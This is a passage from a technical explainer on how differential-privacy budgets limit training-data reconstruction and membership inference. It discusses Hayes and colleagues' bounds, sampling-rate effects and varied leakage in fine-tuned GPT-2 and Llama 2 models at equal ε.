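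The test must almost never flag a wrong candidate. For n = 1,000 and f = 0.01, the list has 100 million candidates, and the false-positive rate must be around one in ten billion. A test with a 0.1% false-positive rate, which is strict for most experiments, would flag about 100,000 wrong candidates. If the test has a low enough false-positive rate and detects about half of the training records, the attacker recovers those records with few or no mistakes.

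Levi and Dagan also construct data for which the attack is still fast even though there are exponentially many possible records. For a type of convex problem, they consider learning algorithms that are accurate on every distribution and use about as few records as that accuracy allows. They prove that any such algorithm exposes a constant fraction of its training set on some distribution, provided the number of dimensions is far larger than n².

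A moderate privacy budget still protects detailed records. By Hayes and colleagues' formula for full-batch training, a test on a model with ρ = 5 can find at most 80% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 0.07% at a rate of one in ten billion. Finding half of them at that lower rate would require ρ of about 20. The reduction also works only if the candidate list is short enough to search or the data is designed to make searching easy. Choosing from 100 million candidates takes only 18.4 nats of information, far less than describing an unknown photograph.

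### The same budget, different leakage

Developers can't rely on ε alone when applying these results. Hayes and colleagues trained for 100 steps with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ while varying the sampling rate, and adjusted the noise to keep the privacy budget the same. Their attacker had ten candidates, so a blind guess was right 10% of the time. The attacker could succeed at most about 20% of the time when each record had a 1% chance of entering a batch, and about 35% when the chance was 99%. Actual attacks succeeded 15% and 32% of the time, respectively, so the sampling rate affected real attacks as well as the bound.

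The likely reason is that ε at a very small δ depends on rare events. When the sampling rate is low, a record is hardly used in most runs, but the few runs in which it enters several batches can determine ε. Average reconstruction success depends more on the ordinary runs. Calculating the limit on reconstruction from the sampling rate, noise multiplier and number of steps, instead of from ε, avoids this problem.

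Language models show a much larger spread. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with many combinations of batch size, learning rate and number of steps, all adjusted to the same ε and δ. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in predicting text. At ε = 8, some 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models revealed over 80% of the test's secrets, which were the genres of invented authors, while others revealed very few.

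The spread and average memorisation both increased with model size (from 117 million to 774 million parameters in GPT-2), ε and the amount of repeated information. Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates were also associated with more memorisation, so tuning for accuracy at a fixed ε often increased leakage.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that ε is independent of p. The budget only limits the maximum leakage, and actual leakage below that limit seems able to vary more in a larger model. The secrets were also easy to infer, because a genre holds only a few bits and paraphrasing the dataset four times put each fact into at least four records, which weakens its guarantee.

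Hu and colleagues conclude that a successful test at one ε can't certify other models with the same or even a smaller ε. A developer who checks a small model for memorisation and then trains a larger one at the same ε would have to test the larger model too.

### When part of a record is enough

A large average error can also hide a harmful leak. At ρ = 500, the guaranteed error in the earlier table is at least 72% for a picture with 3,072 independent values. But an attacker may want only a thumbnail, because a blurred face may be enough to recognise someone. A thumbnail of 8 by 8 colour pixels has 192 values, and for those the same formula guarantees an error of only about 0.5%, which is no real protection.

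Under zCDP, the budget for a group of k records is k²ρ, so if each picture has a budget of 5, a person who appears in ten similar pictures has a budget of 500.

Bourne and Allison's method lets a developer choose which part of a record to protect, such as a region of a picture, a coarse version of the whole picture, or the features that make two faces look alike. Training leaks the same information whichever part is chosen, so the developer only has to recalculate the uncertainty about that part.
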